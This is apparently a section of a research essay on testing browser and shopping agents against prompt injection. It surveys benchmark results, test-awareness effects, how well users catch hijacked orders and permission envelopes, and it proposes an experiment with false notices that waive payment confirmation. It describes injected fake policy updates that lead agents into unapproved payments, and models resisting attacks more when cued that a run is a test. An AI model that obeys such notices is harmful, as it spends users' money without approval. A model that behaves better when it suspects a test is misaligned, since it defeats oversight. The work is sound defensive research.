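*WARD* (2026) reported that its detector, trained against an attacker that evolved alongside it, raised false alarms on only 0.2% to 0.4% of observations from ordinary browsing. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on their own attack pages, no attack succeeded, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Nobody then adapted the attacks to the retrained detector, so adapted attacks may still succeed.

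The successful pages also worked on two other open models, at average rates of 84% to 95%, but the benchmark includes no leading commercial model. It also doesn't test asking the user or enforcing fixed permissions. Its 92% result is evidence against detectors, warnings and guards that rely on a model's judgement.

BrowseSafe++, an extension of BrowseSafe that Chen, Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, tests newer commercial models. Most of its injections come from live websites, where fake policy updates were common enough that the team added a category for them. The injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when replayed unchanged. With up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models. For goals that required changing something, as a payment does, the rates were lower, at 8% for Sonnet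 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

Adaptive tests don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out that their attacker knows the user's task and gets many tries, while a real attacker rarely knows the system, and each failure risks exposure. An adaptive test can also be too easy for the model. They cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one form of structural spoofing.

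The case for training would be much stronger if a model kept asking for confirmation while people and programs that knew its defences made hundreds of attempts to waive it. The attackers' success rate should stay low as the attempts add up, and the model should still handle genuine notices properly. Attackers should also test permission checks by looking for unchecked routes and values missing from the envelope.

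### When the model suspects a test

A model might resist an injected notice because it suspects it is being tested. *WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied 4,608 runs across six leading models and four benchmarks: DoomArena, WASP, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. When asked to classify the purpose of the runs, the models labelled more than half on every benchmark as tests. On three of the four benchmarks, models also raised the possibility without being asked. *WASP* describes its own scenarios as "very realistic", which suggests that human judgements of realism don't reliably predict whether a model will suspect a test.

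Signs that a run is a test make models look safer. When Li and colleagues added an explicit cue that the run was a test, attack success on DoomArena fell by 10.9 percentage points. A neutral cue of the same length didn't have this effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. The average attack success rate on unmodified DoomArena was 22.3%, so if the experiment started near that level, the cue roughly halved attack success.

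The experiment doesn't show that real success rates are 10.9 points higher than published ones, because it measured the effect of telling a model about the test. A model's own unspoken suspicion could have a smaller effect, and the model may suspect a test only when asked, not while it shops.

Li and colleagues also built a more realistic benchmark of 50 tasks, on which 80.7% of attacks succeeded. The new attacks were also harder to resist, so the gap between that rate and 22.3% doesn't measure test awareness.

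The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to be less pessimistic. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, it should do so in real use too, so the test remains a fair guide. The test would mislead only if its environment caused the suspicion. To separate the two causes, the institute summarised tasks from records of its staff's real work with Claude Code and ran them again in a test environment.

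A browser developer could do the same with notices. It could place harmless versions in a shop it controls, let consenting staff use their normal accounts, and repeat the tasks on a test copy of the shop. If agents skipped confirmation equally often in both places, the published test rates would deserve more trust. If they skipped it more often in the live shop, the difference would show how much results such as the zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios may understate the risk.

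Even a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested can recognize an injection in one test and follow it in another. In BrowseSafe++, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate detection test. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist injections during a task.

People also behave differently in studies, where they seldom risk their own money. A service that compares a payment with a fixed limit works the same way in a test as in use, which is an advantage of enforcement. But enforcement can look better in a test than it would in use if the researchers choose tasks whose permissions are easy to write.

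### What users might catch

A confirmation question is useful if the user refuses actions that the model was tricked into proposing. Anthropic's study of coding prompts gives reason to doubt that users will, but the dangerous command in that study didn't come from an agent that someone had misled.

The evidence is clearer on what users need to look at. *AgentDrift* (2026) examined recorded runs in which injections had hijacked an agent, looking for three warning signs: an outside recipient, an outside web address and suspicious wording. About one in five of these runs had none of the signs and could be identified only by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request.

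Suspicious wording was a particularly poor guide to whether an attack would succeed. It appeared in 71% of the hijacked runs but in 95% of the runs where the attack failed. Teaching shoppers to look for it would focus them on the wrong signal.

A good test would have people shop through an agent for several weeks with money they could keep. Researchers would occasionally insert a wrong order, taken from a run where a false notice had misled a model. Half the shoppers would see the agent's summary, and half would see the seller and total from the payment request. If the second group refused most of the wrong orders and approved nearly all the right ones, the case for asking shoppers to confirm would be strong. If the two groups did equally badly, better information wouldn't be enough, and the confirmation request would need to be rarer or harder to click past.

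### Permissions for ordinary requests

The ten tasks in the November benchmark show roughly how much a user's request settles in advance. In seven, the agent only has to find or summarise something, such as the day's news or the cheapest 55-inch television. Before the agent opened a page, an envelope for these tasks could forbid payments, downloads and new permissions. If enforced outside the model, it would have stopped the benchmark's downloads and permission grants, regardless of the text in the pop-ups.

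Whether to allow signing in is less clear-cut. In one task, the agent has to find a well-reviewed babysitter, and a site might show reviews only to users who sign in. An envelope that forbade signing in could block the task, but one that allowed it would have to name the genuine site so that the agent couldn't enter a password into a fake form elsewhere.

The other three tasks ask the agent to buy glasses or book a place to stay at the lowest price. None gives a maximum price, so the agent would have to ask the user for one before starting. There are only ten tasks, and researchers chose them all, so the seven-to-three split doesn't show how common each kind is.

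Many requests are more open-ended than these. *RAISED* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents plan as they go while shopping, handling daily tasks and working on GitHub. An agent that learns what it needs only halfway through is the hardest case for an envelope fixed at the start.

To test whether envelopes work for everyday use, researchers could collect requests in people's own words and have software write an envelope for each before the agent opens a page. They would then count the legitimate actions the envelopes blocked, the unwanted ones they allowed and the extra questions users had to answer. If few legitimate orders failed and most users had to answer at most one question, there would be a strong case for making enforcement the default for purchases. If envelopes often blocked legitimate actions, enforcement would suit only tasks with exact values, such as paying a known bill.

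### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that agents visit 1,000 hostile pages and the model acts on the notice on 10 of them. Users see a confirmation question in 9 of those cases and approve 80% of the time, which lets through 7.2 actions on average. The tenth action goes through without a question, so an average of 8.2 harmful actions complete.

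If N is the number of pages, a the share on which the model acts, q the share of those cases in which a question appears, and p the share of questions that users approve, then

completed actions = N × a × [(1 − q) + q × p].

The table changes the figures in turn.

| Change | Harmful actions completed |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 8.2 |
| The model acts on 5 pages | 4.1 |
| The model acts on 100 pages | 82 |
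| The question always appears | 8.0 |
| The question appears half the time | 9.0 |
| Users approve 50% | 5.5 |
| Users approve 20% | 2.8 |
| Users approve 20% and the question always appears | 2.0 |

Halving the model's mistakes halves the harm regardless of the other figures. Showing the confirmation question every time prevents 0.2 actions when users approve 80% of what they see, and 0.8 when they approve 20%. If users approve most of what they see, a developer will therefore gain little by making the question appear every time without also making it easier to judge.

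The formula is correct only if q and p describe cases where the model has already gone wrong. But a developer is more likely to measure each safeguard separately. Suppose the question appears before 98% of ordinary purchases in one test, and users approve only 20% of clearly displayed wrong totals in another. With these values, the formula gives about 2.2 completed actions.

Now suppose the notice says confirmation is waived and the higher total is routine. Because of the notice, the agent skips the question in half the cases. In the other half, the agent repeats the notice's explanation in its summary, and users approve 90% of the actions. The result is 9.5 completed actions, more than four times the estimate. Both tests were accurate, but neither included a notice that affected both the agent and the summary.

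The error has a simple mathematical form. Let f be the chance that the model acts on a given page, and g the chance that nothing afterwards stops the action. Across all pages,

average of (f × g) = (average of f) × (average of g) + covariance of f and g.

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance between the failures, which is positive when pages that fool the model also tend to fool the user. Taking the details in the confirmation question from the payment request should reduce the covariance, because the notice then has less influence on what the user reads.

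BrowseSafe++ shows how large the error can be between models. Multiplying the attack success rates against its seven agents predicts that about 12% of tasks would be vulnerable with all seven, but the actual figure was 28%, even though the attacker had adapted the injections to each agent separately. When an attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, attacks on the same task also succeeded against all six others about 90% of the time. A person or a bank's payment check probably differs from a model more than two models differ from each other, so their failures may overlap less. Measuring how much less would require testing them on the same notices.

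### The missing experiment

A test of the shop's notice needs four versions of one false text, matched for length, position and appearance. One would claim policy authority and waive confirmation, one would only claim authority, one would only waive confirmation, and one would do neither.

Each version would be tested with three kinds of confirmation, making 12 combinations. In the first, the model decides whether to ask. In the second, ordinary code triggers a question for the user to answer. In the third, the payment service checks the request against a task envelope that requires proof of approval.

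The four versions separate effects that existing studies mix together. If r is the rate at which agents attempt an unapproved payment, with A for authority and W for a waiver, the extra effect of combining the two is

(r with A and W − r with W only) − (r with A only − r with neither).

A positive result would mean that official language increases the persuasiveness of a waiver more than that of an ordinary notice. If the result were near zero and the waiver worked equally well without the official language, developers would have little reason to train models against that language in particular.

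The controls matter as much as the attacks, because an agent that never pays would pass any test that contained only false notices.

| Notice on the page | Order | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| False, in all four versions | Within the limit, not approved | No payment until the user approves |
| False, in all four versions | Above the limit | No payment at that total |
| Genuine, about the shop's own terms | Within the limit, not approved | Agent deals with the terms and still asks the user |
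| Genuine, about the shop's own terms | Within the limit, approved | Payment completes |
| None | Within the limit, approved | Payment completes |

The agent must also encounter the notice in every run. *MobileProbe* (2026), which tests agents on phones, notes that agents take different routes through the same task, so one may never meet an attack placed at a fixed point. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) notes that a low success rate is evidence of robustness only when exposure is high. High exposure is fairly easy to arrange at a checkout, since every completed order passes through it, but researchers should still confirm that the words reached the model as text or pixels.

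*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) used a similar design. It tested every combination of two tasks, two models, three styles of injected text and two formatting conditions, with 50 fresh runs of each, for 1,200 runs in all. Human reviewers read every record and noted whether the agent's final answer told the user about the suspicious content. The shop experiment should record this too, along with whether and what the agent asked, how the user answered and whether the payment completed.

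Fifty runs per combination would be too few to detect a modest effect. Researchers would need about 330 runs in each of the two groups compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, the size of the authority effect that Meincke and colleagues found in conversation. Those runs should cover many shops and several wordings of each version.

Testing the users would be the most expensive part. To save money, researchers could record the questions that agents ask after reading each version, then mix them with many genuine questions and show them to shoppers. Some shoppers would see the agent's summary and others the payment's own details. Comparing the two groups would show how much relying on the agent's summary increases the overlap between the agent's mistakes and the shoppers' mistakes.

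Finally, the researchers should let attackers who know each defence reword the notices, while keeping each version's combination of authority and waiver. They should report results after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Whenever somebody changes a defence in response, they should also rerun the genuine notices and approved orders. Without that rerun, a developer could get a perfect score by retraining the agent to refuse almost everything at a checkout.
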